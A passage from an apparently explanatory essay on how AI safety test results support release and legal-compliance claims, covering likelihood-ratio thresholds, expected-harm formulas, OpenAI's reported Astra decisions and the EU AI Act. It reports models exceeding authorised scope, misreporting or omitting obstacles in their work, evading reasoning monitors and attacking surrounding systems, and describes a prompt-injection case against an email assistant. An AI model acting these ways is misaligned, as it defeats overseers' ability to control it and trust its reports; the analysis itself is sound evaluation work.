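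$$P\,C_u \le (1-P)\,C_d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{P}{1-P} \le \frac{1}{L}.$$

The fraction $P/(1-P)$ is the odds, after the test, that the system is unsafe, which equal the prior odds $O$ times the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. The company should therefore release the system only if

$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O}.$$

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds. The required likelihood ratio is 1/(100 × 1), or 0.01. The next table shows how many clean trials are needed to reach this ratio, under the same assumptions as Kaur's claims ladder. The figures for L = 10 are from the ladder, and the last column is calculated with the same formula.

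| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Clean trials if L = 10 | If L = 100 | If L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

Each time people judge an unsafe release to be ten times worse, they need the same number of extra trials, but each time they lower the harm rate they treat as unsafe by a factor of ten, they need about ten times as many trials. People who argue over whether a breach is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a delay may therefore be arguing over the less important number. The harm rate they treat as unsafe matters more, and choosing it is also a value judgement.

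The same test result can raise or lower the odds that an assistant is unsafe, depending on which success rates the company considers unsafe and acceptable. The email team saw five successes in 500, which is about 2.6 times as likely if the true rate is 1% as if it is 0.5%. If the company considers 1% unsafe and 0.5% acceptable, the result therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by about 2.6. If those odds were even before the test, the company should delay the release unless a needless delay would be worse than an unsafe release. If it considers 5% unsafe and 2.5% acceptable, the same result divides the odds that the assistant is unsafe by about 12,000.

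Prior odds can affect a release decision as much as evidence does. Someone who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, but starts out thinking the odds are 100 to 1 that the system is acceptable, needs a likelihood ratio of only 1 and could release it without any test. A developer might hold that view because it knows its safeguards well or because it is overconfident, and a reader can't tell which unless the developer states its prior odds and the reasons for them.

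### The same data and two decisions

Two parties can accept the same data, start with the same prior odds and still decide differently without either making a mistake. Suppose releasing an unsafe assistant would cost the company \$1 million in lost business and its clients \$9 million, while a needless delay would cost the company \$100,000. $L$ is then 10 if the company counts only its own losses, and 100 if it also counts its clients' losses.

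Suppose a new version of the assistant gets through 500 independent trials without a failure. If an unsafe assistant fails 1% of trials and an acceptable one fails 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.08. Starting from even odds, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall to 0.08, or a probability of about 7%. The company releases the assistant because it needs odds of 0.1 or less, but the clients object because they need 0.01 or less.

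Another 415 clean trials would satisfy both. More testing can therefore end a dispute about whether to release a system without bringing the parties' values any closer. It wouldn't help the bakery and hospital managers described earlier, because they already agreed on the facts.

A restricted release can also resolve their disagreement. If the assistant could read mail but not forward it, an unsafe release might cost everyone \$1 million in total instead of \$10 million, which would reduce the clients' $L$ to 10. The 500 clean trials would then be enough for them too. The restriction would make the assistant less useful, but the formula leaves this out because it allows only release or delay. The formula also assigns privacy a dollar value and treats a 1% chance of losing \$10 million as no worse than a certain loss of \$100,000. A small firm could reasonably reject that comparison if losing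 \$10 million would bankrupt it.

### Should the measurement contain the judgement?

Yu and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks are "normative rather than descriptive". GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but one might judge it less safe because it is capable enough to help someone design a weapon. They think benchmark developers should state whose values define the harms and relate the scores to real-world harm.

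Their method for doing that adds severity to the kind of calculation that gave the forecast of monthly attacks:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{prevalence} \times \text{severity}.$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with copyright. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo reproduced protected material in about 0.6% of jailbreak attempts that asked for it. About 1% of real chatbot conversations contain known jailbreak patterns. A platform with 1,000 daily users might receive 3.65 million queries a year, which at these rates would produce about 219 infringing replies. Comparing lawsuits with takedown notices suggests that roughly 0.2% of infringements lead to a claim for money, and a typical award is \$31,591. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of about \$14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, \$10,000.

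They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and acknowledge that the 1% is a placeholder, since nobody knows how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright. The value judgements deserve as much attention as the missing data. Multiplying by 0.2% measures the platform's legal bills. It leaves out the infringements whose victims never sue, which are nearly all of them, though a novelist would want them counted.

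Using the typical award is also a choice about how to average mild and severe outcomes. Yu and colleagues averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of the few very large ones, because they wanted a baseline rather than a worst case. But expected losses depend on the ordinary average. The published cut-off points suggest that the awards follow a bell-shaped curve on the logarithmic scale. If they do, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected loss rises to roughly \$180,000.

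Including prevalence can also change what a number measures. In the mental-health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in the suicide-attempt scenarios, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official deciding where an improvement would help most should look at the burden, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots should look at the rate of inadequate responses.

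A more basic objection to such calculations is that multiplying probabilities suits machines whose parts fail at random, but AI systems often cause harm through complicated interactions with people and institutions. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use probability estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

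The opposing view is that evaluators should report only the measurement and leave the judgement to whoever has the authority to make it. Cizek's objection to combining what a score means with whether to use it lends some support to this view. Kaur's reporting template is an example of how it could be applied. The template has one row for the number of trials, another for the number of harmful results, and a separate row for the evidence threshold and the $L$ and $O$ used to calculate it. Clients who reject the company's $L$ can substitute their own and still use the counts.

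Yu and colleagues are right that evaluators can't report a neutral measurement, because somebody has to decide which harms to count. But once the evaluators have written that decision down, "5 of 500" is a fact that people with other values can check and use, as the advocates of separation say. This is a large practical advantage, since otherwise every critic would have to run a new test. The two positions are closer than they sound. Yu and colleagues advise evaluators to report an "observed rate" instead of a probability, and their formula keeps the failure rate, prevalence and severity separate, so anyone can replace the typical award with the ordinary average. The value judgements to worry about are those that a reader can't find and change, such as equal weights in a success rate.

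### OpenAI's two decisions in September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released one model after rating it at the highest level of the company's scale for dangerous cyber capability. That same month, it shelved the next model for failing tests of alignment, which measure whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. Separating the finding, the policy threshold and the decision in each case resolves the apparent inconsistency.

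| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | It found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built working attacks from them | It exceeded its authorised scope in some tests and didn't always report its actions accurately |
| Policy threshold | "Critical" cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release | A bar for staying within scope and reporting honestly to users |
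| Decision | Release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities reserved for a small group | No October release |

OpenAI took precautions before it had a firm finding about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Taking precautions because danger can't be ruled out puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, which makes sense when an unsafe release would do much more harm than a delay.

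By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The evidence included a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it took control of a computer through the browser and, separately, turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of the operating system.

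Rating the model "Critical" based on these results required judgement because the policy does not state how many systems count as "many". The rating determined what safeguards OpenAI needed, but not whether to release the model. OpenAI then had to judge, without a numerical threshold, whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

That judgement was based partly on Astra refusing 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, so the figure doesn't mean that 8.5% of attackers would succeed. It also doesn't show that the refusals are good enough. OpenAI had already released Sol with a much lower refusal rate, but a more dangerous model needs a higher one.

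Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, while a small group of trusted testers had the most powerful cyber capabilities. Like the email assistant without permission to forward mail, a restricted model can do less damage if the safety judgement is wrong, so its developer can reasonably release it on weaker evidence.

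The findings were also mixed. In tests designed to elicit attacks on surrounding systems instead of work on the assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. It also reports that Astra-class models could evade this monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Someone who trusts alignment tests less and monitoring more than OpenAI does could accept all these results and still oppose the release.

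Some disagreements about the verdict are about inference rather than values. A commentary on LessWrong, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, welcomes several of the improvements but objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks. Better tests could in principle settle this dispute. OpenAI has since updated some of the alignment evaluations, as it noted in Astra's system card on 22 September, so anyone reviewing the release decision should check which version the decision relied on.

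The account of GPT-6.1 Astra comes mainly from press reports of statements by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

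A finding that a model did worse than its predecessor doesn't by itself mean that the model is unfit for release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this model had improved in other ways, including being less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A needless delay may also have seemed to do little harm, since customers already had GPT-6 Astra and would miss only the improvements. The standard also depends on who will use the model. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports Jain's statement that OpenAI applies an extremely high standard when it makes models available to users.

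A later release shows how little outsiders can infer about that standard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds like part of the problem with GPT-6.1, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, the rest of the model's behaviour may have been better, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. To tell which, a reader would need both models' results on the same tests and the minimum result OpenAI required.

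## Judging whether a system complies with the law

The claim "the assistant complies with the law" combines the answers to three questions: whether the assistant passes a technical check, whether it meets the legal requirement, and who has the authority to decide that it does. The claim may sound easier to settle than "the assistant is secure enough" because a company can't choose what a statute requires, whereas OpenAI could set its own standard for releasing a model.

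Suppose the email company decides that at most 2% of its hostile test messages may succeed. The assistant passes because only 1.0% succeed. No law sets this limit, so the company's lawyers still have to judge whether an assistant that passes meets the legal requirement. Even if they think it does, a regulator may disagree, and a court can overrule them both.

The EU's AI Act shows the difference well because it states security duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

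### Which duties apply, and from when

A legal claim can fail regardless of the test results, because the rule may not cover the system or may not apply yet. Article 15 of the Act, which deals with cybersecurity, covers only "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, and systems that form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

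An ordinary email assistant probably belongs to neither group. The product rules mostly concern "safety components", and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law that amends the Act, explains that systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience have no safety function. But if the company offered the assistant for filtering emailed job applications, it would probably be high-risk. The 500 test messages would then be evidence about whether the assistant meets a legal duty that did not apply to it before, even if the software was the same.

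The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), also delayed the high-risk requirements. They were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Leaseurope, a trade association, 2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A company that says in late 2026 that its recruitment tool "complies with Article 15" is therefore describing its readiness for a duty that doesn't apply yet.

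One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, as were the national arrangements for assessing conformity. Older guides may not reflect the amended law. Readers can check them against Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the added and deleted words in colour.

### What Article 15 asks for

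Some parts of Article 15 concern how a system behaves under attack, which a test can measure. Others concern documents, procedures or a judgement about what is appropriate.

| What Article 15 requires | What a test can contribute | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An "appropriate level" of cybersecurity (paragraph 1) | How often the attacks in the test succeeded | Which level is appropriate |
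| Consistent performance throughout the system's life (paragraph 1) | A result for each tested version | Whether the provider will test later versions |
| A declaration of accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (paragraph 3) | The figures to declare | Whether the instructions contain them |
| A system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults (paragraph 4) | How the system behaves when something breaks | What more the provider could have done |
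| Resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities (paragraph 5) | Which attacks worked, and how often | How much resilience is enough, and against whom |
| Measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, "where appropriate" (paragraph 5) | Whether a filter or an alarm works | Which measures this system needs, and whether staff follow the procedures |

A summary of a law can omit qualifying words. The short summary above the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists the kinds of attack that providers should guard against but omits "where appropriate". The Commission warns that its summaries aren't legally binding, so a report should quote the article itself.

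Paragraph 5 begins by stating, without qualification, that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. If that meant no attack may ever succeed, five successful messages would put a high-risk assistant in breach. No provider could demonstrate compliance, because no test can show that such a system resists every attack.

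A more workable reading is that resilience is a matter of degree. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and paragraph 5 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". I expect most lawyers would prefer this reading, but the choice is a question of legal interpretation that an attack success rate cannot settle.

Machine-learning researchers often call a model "robust" when it withstands attackers, but Article 15 treats errors and faults under robustness and attackers under cybersecurity. A result on "adversarial robustness" therefore belongs mainly under paragraph 5, the cybersecurity paragraph. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the matching rules for general-purpose models.

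Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The tested level is an observation and the expected level is a prediction, so an evaluator should take care to distinguish them. A provider that prints "1.0%" for both has made a prediction without the evidence to support it.

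### Standards, assessments and the power to decide

Under Article 40, providers can deal with the Act's vague words by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to it meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them.

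The presumption is a rule about the burden of proof. An authority can still show that the system does not comply, and a provider that does not follow the standard can still try to show compliance another way. A high score on a private benchmark creates no presumption, however demanding the benchmark is. If a standard's only requirement on hidden instructions were to test for them and document the results, a provider could meet that requirement even if the attacks often succeeded.

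Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside inspector. It checks its quality-management system and verifies that its development process matches the technical documentation. It also examines that documentation, of which attack tests are one part, against the requirements.

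Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. AI systems in products such as medical devices generally go through the assessment that already exists for the product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so a certificate or declaration for one version may not cover a later one.

After that, national market surveillance authorities can investigate a system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it, and courts can review those decisions. A security firm that runs 500 attacks can report that the assistant passed its test and give an opinion on whether the assistant meets the requirement, but that opinion isn't binding.

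General-purpose models are subject to different rules. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has imposed four main duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones.

| Duty in Article 55 | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing | The test is itself part of what the law requires |
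| Assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU | Evidence about some of the risks, and about whether a safeguard works |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | Very little, since this concerns real events and the provider's procedures |
| Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Evidence about the attacks tried, but no answer to what is adequate |

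A provider can perform the testing duty properly and get an alarming result. If it then does nothing, it may breach its duty to mitigate risks. The statement "The provider carried out adversarial testing as Article 55 requires" is therefore about the provider's conduct, and it can be true whether or not the model did well. The Commission supervises these duties, and providers can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

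### Turning the Act into benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to translate the whole Act into tests for language models. They restated its legal requirements as technical properties that researchers already study, chose benchmarks for each property, and ran them on 12 models.

Guldimann and colleagues used two sets of handwritten attack prompts to test resilience to cyberattacks. TensorTrust tests whether an attacker can hijack a model's task or make it reveal its hidden instructions, and LLM RuLES tests whether a model follows given rules in 14 scenarios. They link these tests to Article 15 and the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

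The two benchmarks cover less than the law does. They test the model in isolation, while Article 15 applies to a whole system, including its filters, tools and permissions. Article 55 also covers physical infrastructure, so a model could resist every prompt in both benchmarks and someone could still copy it from a poorly protected server.

Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for measuring whether a language model's output is explainable, and no clear technical definition of corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). They note that words like "appropriate" leave the required extent open, and that legal texts do this on purpose to give judges discretion. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. A good score shows that a system did well on the technical check, and may inform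 an opinion on whether it meets the legal requirement.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) started with existing benchmarks and examined which of the Act's concerns the questions address. They took their categories from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that may contribute to systemic risk.

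The study began with the benchmarks that five large developers report and selected six sets with 194,955 questions in total. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so it then labelled all the questions. Its agreement with the experts beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

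On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned a lack of reliable performance. Prandi and colleagues consider evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research central to losing control of an AI system, but no question addressed any of these capabilities. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities.

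A question can belong to several categories, so the two percentages are not shares of one total, and the published averages for all categories add up to about 136%. Each benchmark also counts equally in the average, so the 790 questions of TruthfulQA weigh as much as the 115,700 of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If each question is counted equally instead, about 54% fall under hallucination, 29% under discriminatory bias and 19% under reliability, which puts bias ahead of reliability.

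Many labels are also applied broadly. MMLU supplies most of the questions on hallucination because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination in the study. The classifier also assigned 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, to a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number to hallucination. These counts seem to reflect a quirk of the classifier more than the content of the exam.

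Grouping categories can hide a gap. Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage for the risk of "harmful manipulation", but that figure includes the questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. A compliance officer who saw only the 88.2% could easily conclude that the benchmarks covered the risk adequately.

The findings of zero coverage are more convincing, but they come from six general benchmarks, none of which is a security test. SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, was on the list of benchmarks that developers report but was not among the final six. The count of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats therefore partly reflects which benchmarks were selected. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations.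 Caban later said the zero coverage applied to "the entire public benchmark corpus", a much broader claim than the study supports.

The study justifies its main conclusion that these public benchmarks can't on their own supply the evidence of risk assessment that the code calls for. It doesn't show that a particular developer lacks such evidence. Full coverage also wouldn't show that a model is safe, because a benchmark could contain 10,000 questions on evading oversight and a model could do alarmingly well on all of them.

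### What automated checks do well

Automation has advantages for the many legal and contractual requirements that concern settings a computer can read. In *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking*, Kunz, Haas and colleagues (2026) propose a method for turning a written requirement into a check. They divide the requirement into up to six parts: who must act, what they must do, which resource it concerns, by what means, within what scope and for what purpose. They then connect the resource and the means to a shared vocabulary and write a small program that compares the actual setting with a target value.

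One example comes from C5, a German catalogue of requirements for cloud services. It requires the provider to have established "procedures and technical measures for strong encryption and authentication" for customer data that crosses public networks. The metric derived from this requirement checks whether a resource encrypts its connections with an approved protocol, such as TLS.

A program can run this check on thousands of resources every day and apply the same rule each time. A yearly audit could miss a server where somebody switched off encryption in March. Each metric has a version number, so an auditor can later find the exact rule behind a result. The target value is separate from the rest of the metric, which lets a company replace an outdated protocol without rewriting the check. Several standards can also share one metric.

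The metric in this example leaves out parts of the requirement. It covers encryption but not authentication, and it doesn't cover whether the provider has established any procedures. Somebody also had to choose the list of approved protocols that count as "strong". Other metrics or manual evidence could fill some of these gaps, but Kunz and colleagues say that automatic checks can't fully cover requirements written for human interpretation. They also warn that companies may optimise for the metrics instead of for security. Human auditors may similarly concentrate on whatever is easiest to verify. Nobody has yet compared the method's coverage with that of ordinary audits, and the paper leaves this comparison for future work.

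Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, asked 16 AI models to write code that sets up servers. Without security guidance, all 16 produced code with security weaknesses. When the researchers put the requirements of a widely used security checklist into the prompt, four models produced compliant code. The best met 95% to 100% of the checklist, compared with 23% to 43% for code written by people. This is an improvement on the listed requirements, but the prompt contained the checklist used to score the code, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on a weakness the checklist omits. The researchers also note that complying with a framework doesn't guarantee security.

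A check can also be too shallow to provide any evidence of how a system behaves. *Article 15*, a guide to demonstrating compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if those reports described very poor results.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) offers four tests for deciding which requirements to automate: whether software can observe the relevant event, whether the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, whether there is time to intervene, and whether records can later show what happened. For the email assistant, "never send attachments to outside addresses" passes all four, so the mail server can enforce it. "An employee approved each payment" may be easier to audit afterwards. "The level of cybersecurity is appropriate"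 needs human judgement because there is no clear rule for software to apply.

### When the scanner issues the certificate

Shops that accept payment cards must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and approved companies have long used automated scans to check many online shops for violations. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how well these scans work.

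The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart, with 35 vulnerabilities related to the standard that they could switch on or off, and tested six scanners on it. None fully complied with the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops could obtain certificates while they still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then wrote a lightweight scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

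BuggyCart is strong evidence because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, as with the positive controls that evaluators use to test their attackers. The shop passed the scan even though it did not meet the standard, and the scanning company had the authority to certify it. The 86% is a separate finding that depends on the accuracy of the researchers' own scanner. It isn't the error rate of the six commercial scanners. Tests of six scanners in 2019 are weak evidence about the products on sale now, but a buyer can repeat the experiment by running a scanner on a system with known faults.

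### What the attestation of a live test certifies

EU financial law requires a much more demanding test, but the resulting certification covers less than people might expect. Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms that authorities select, partly for their importance to the financial system. These firms must undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, unless the authority changes the frequency. The testers imitate real attackers and target the live systems that support critical or important functions.

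At the end, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, its plans for fixing the problems, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation under Article 26(7), confirming, based on those documents, that the firm performed the test as required. The attestation is meant to let authorities in other countries recognise the test, so that the firm doesn't have to repeat it for each of them.

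The attestation therefore doesn't certify that the attackers failed. A bank whose payment system they entered within an hour could still receive it if the bank had run the test properly and agreed a plan to fix the problems. A bank that kept the attackers out could receive the same document. A customer who wants to compare the two banks would need the findings, which are usually confidential.

The attestation does not depend on a good result, which is sensible because banks would otherwise have a reason to hire weak testers. Whatever the test found, a bank can accurately say "the authority attested that our test met the requirements of Article 26", but not "the authority certified our security".

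### When a log can support a legal finding

Investigators may also want to establish what an AI system did on a particular day. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but even a complete log may not be enough to answer a legal question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a criterion for when it is.

The criterion covers yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether a person could have intervened. A record is enough to answer such a question if some procedure can recover the correct answer from it alone, for every case in the question's scope. Janssen argues that this requires the record to assign events to the relevant legal categories, which he calls typing, and to contain the relation the answer depends on, such as where information came from or whether an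 authorisation was valid at the time.

Suppose the email assistant's log for one morning reads "10:02, read message 317" and "10:03, sent file to outside address, permitted". The company wants to know whether a hidden instruction caused the assistant to send out personal data. In one possible history, an employee asked the assistant to send a harmless price list. In another, the assistant followed a hidden instruction in message 317 to send a client's medical file. Both histories leave the same two lines, so no procedure that uses only those lines can tell them apart, even if a seal proves that nobody altered the log.

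To answer the question, the company would need a log showing that the file contained personal data and whether the assistant sent it because of the employee's request or the hidden instruction. The cause is difficult to establish because a log can record that the hidden instruction was in the model's context when it acted, but not that the instruction caused the action. Janssen accepts that his criterion can't be applied to what happens inside a model. The company could rerun the session several times with and without the hidden instruction. If the assistant sent the file only when the instruction was present, that would be good evidence that the instruction was the cause.

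The email team's test log supports such a finding better than the production log does. The team knows which text was hostile, and each run contains one message in a fresh session, so little besides the hostile text could explain an unrequested action. In a real mailbox, the assistant may have read 40 messages before it acted.

A record must contain whichever facts the finding depends on, and these do not always include both typing and a relation. Janssen's own plan for an experiment includes a question that depends on typing but not on a relation. Sometimes a log can answer a question with neither. If a complete log shows that the assistant sent nothing all day, then it sent no personal data, whatever categories the log uses. The general requirement is close to a truism, but it is a useful checklist for deciding what to log before an incident.

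A court also rarely relies on one record. It can combine an incomplete log with the file itself and the employee's testimony, and in a civil case it may not need certainty. So a log that only raises a suspicion on its own can still help establish a finding. Conversely, a record with all the right labels may be false or incomplete, which is why Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. He plans to test it by giving three panels of experts different versions of the same records, but has reported no results.

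The criterion expressly excludes robustness because robustness is a property of many actions rather than a finding about one event. Logs may help to show that the assistant leaked a file on 3 March, but even perfect logs would not by themselves establish whether its cybersecurity is "appropriate".

### The strongest legal sentence about the email assistant

If the company offers the assistant for filtering job applications, it could write this in its technical documentation:

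> We treat the assistant as a high-risk AI system. In a test of the version described above, an automated judge counted 5 successful attacks in 500 messages with hidden instructions. For attacks of this kind, the result is evidence relevant to Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, but it does not by itself establish that the assistant meets that requirement.

From the count alone, the company can say only that the result is "relevant to" Article 15(5). Before writing "the assistant meets Article 15(5)", the company would also need evidence about other attacks and about its measures for detecting and responding to them, and a reasoned view of what is appropriate for a recruitment tool. Even then, the statement would be the company's own assessment, and writing "the assistant has been shown to comply" would hide who made the judgement.

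The count doesn't show that the company broke the law either, unless the law requires the assistant to resist every attack. But if one of the five messages exposed an applicant's file and the company released the assistant without fixing the problem, a regulator could use the test as evidence that the company knew about it.

If the assistant isn't high-risk, the company should leave Article 15 out. Its more immediate concern is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which already requires "appropriate" security for personal data, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing the security measures. To show that it has such a process, the company would need a schedule and the results of later tests in addition to its one test of 500 messages.

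## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

The email company's marketing department wants to write "our assistant is secure against prompt injection and ready for regulated use". The company can get from that sentence to one its test supports in six steps:

1. Write down the claim you want to make.
2. Decide which kinds of statement it contains.
3. List the assumptions that connect it to the data.
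4. Name the evidence for each assumption.
5. Cut the claim back until the evidence covers it.
6. State what would defeat it and when it expires.

Evaluators should write the claim before they run the test, because a team that has already seen its results can pick a claim to suit them. Kaur recommends that evaluators publicly register the kinds of harm they will test for, the rates they want to be able to detect, their sampling method and their decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment.

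### Taking the sentence apart

"Secure against prompt injection" is an inference about attacks in general, and customers will also read it as a prediction about their own mailboxes. "Ready for regulated use" is a vague normative statement. It could mean that the law allows a bank to use the assistant, or only that the company thinks it is good enough for a bank. The sentence contains no observation, so a reader can't check any part of it against the test log.

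Suppose the company has tested its harness with a dummy agent that obeys every instruction, but has done no other checks. Its list of assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The harness delivered the hidden instructions | The dummy agent failed all 500 tests | The company can report the count |
| The judge's verdicts are right | Nobody has read the transcripts | Write "the judge counted 5", not "5 attacks succeeded" |
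| The 500 messages represent prompt injection in general | None, because the team wrote them itself | Limit the inference to messages this team would write |
| Attackers won't adapt | None, because the team sent each message once | Remove "secure" |
| Customers receive about as much hostile mail as the company expects | None, because nobody has counted it | Make no prediction |
| The law asks for what the test measured | None, because no lawyer has examined a particular use | Remove "ready for regulated use" |

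An assumption without evidence may still be true, so the company needs a way to record what it doesn't know. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes writing down each conclusion with its evidence, the boundary within which it holds, and one of four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. "Unresolved" means the experiment can't distinguish between the possible explanations. Alzahrani warns against treating it as a weak form of "supported".

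Alzahrani tested the method on an agent that manages investments in a simulated market. Giving one component perfect information about the state of the market didn't detectably improve the results. But a later component may have ignored that information, so the test didn't show how important the first component was. The email company could face the same problem if it switched off its mail filter and the judge still counted 5 successes. The filter might be useless, or the model might already resist every message in the test that the filter would have caught. To find out, the company would need to test the filter with attacks that the model obeys.

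In the same study, bypassing a check meant to approve the agent's market scenarios made no visible difference to the outcomes. Good results therefore don't show that a safeguard is working, or even that it is on. The agent contained no language model, so the findings may not carry over to an email assistant, but the four verdicts are useful for any system.

### Boundaries and an expiry date

A claim without an expiry date can stay on a company's website long after the product has changed. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose a standard format for claims about AI agents that includes one. Their "Agent Reliability Profile" states that an agent functions reliably within four boundaries. For a cautious trial of the email assistant, these might be:

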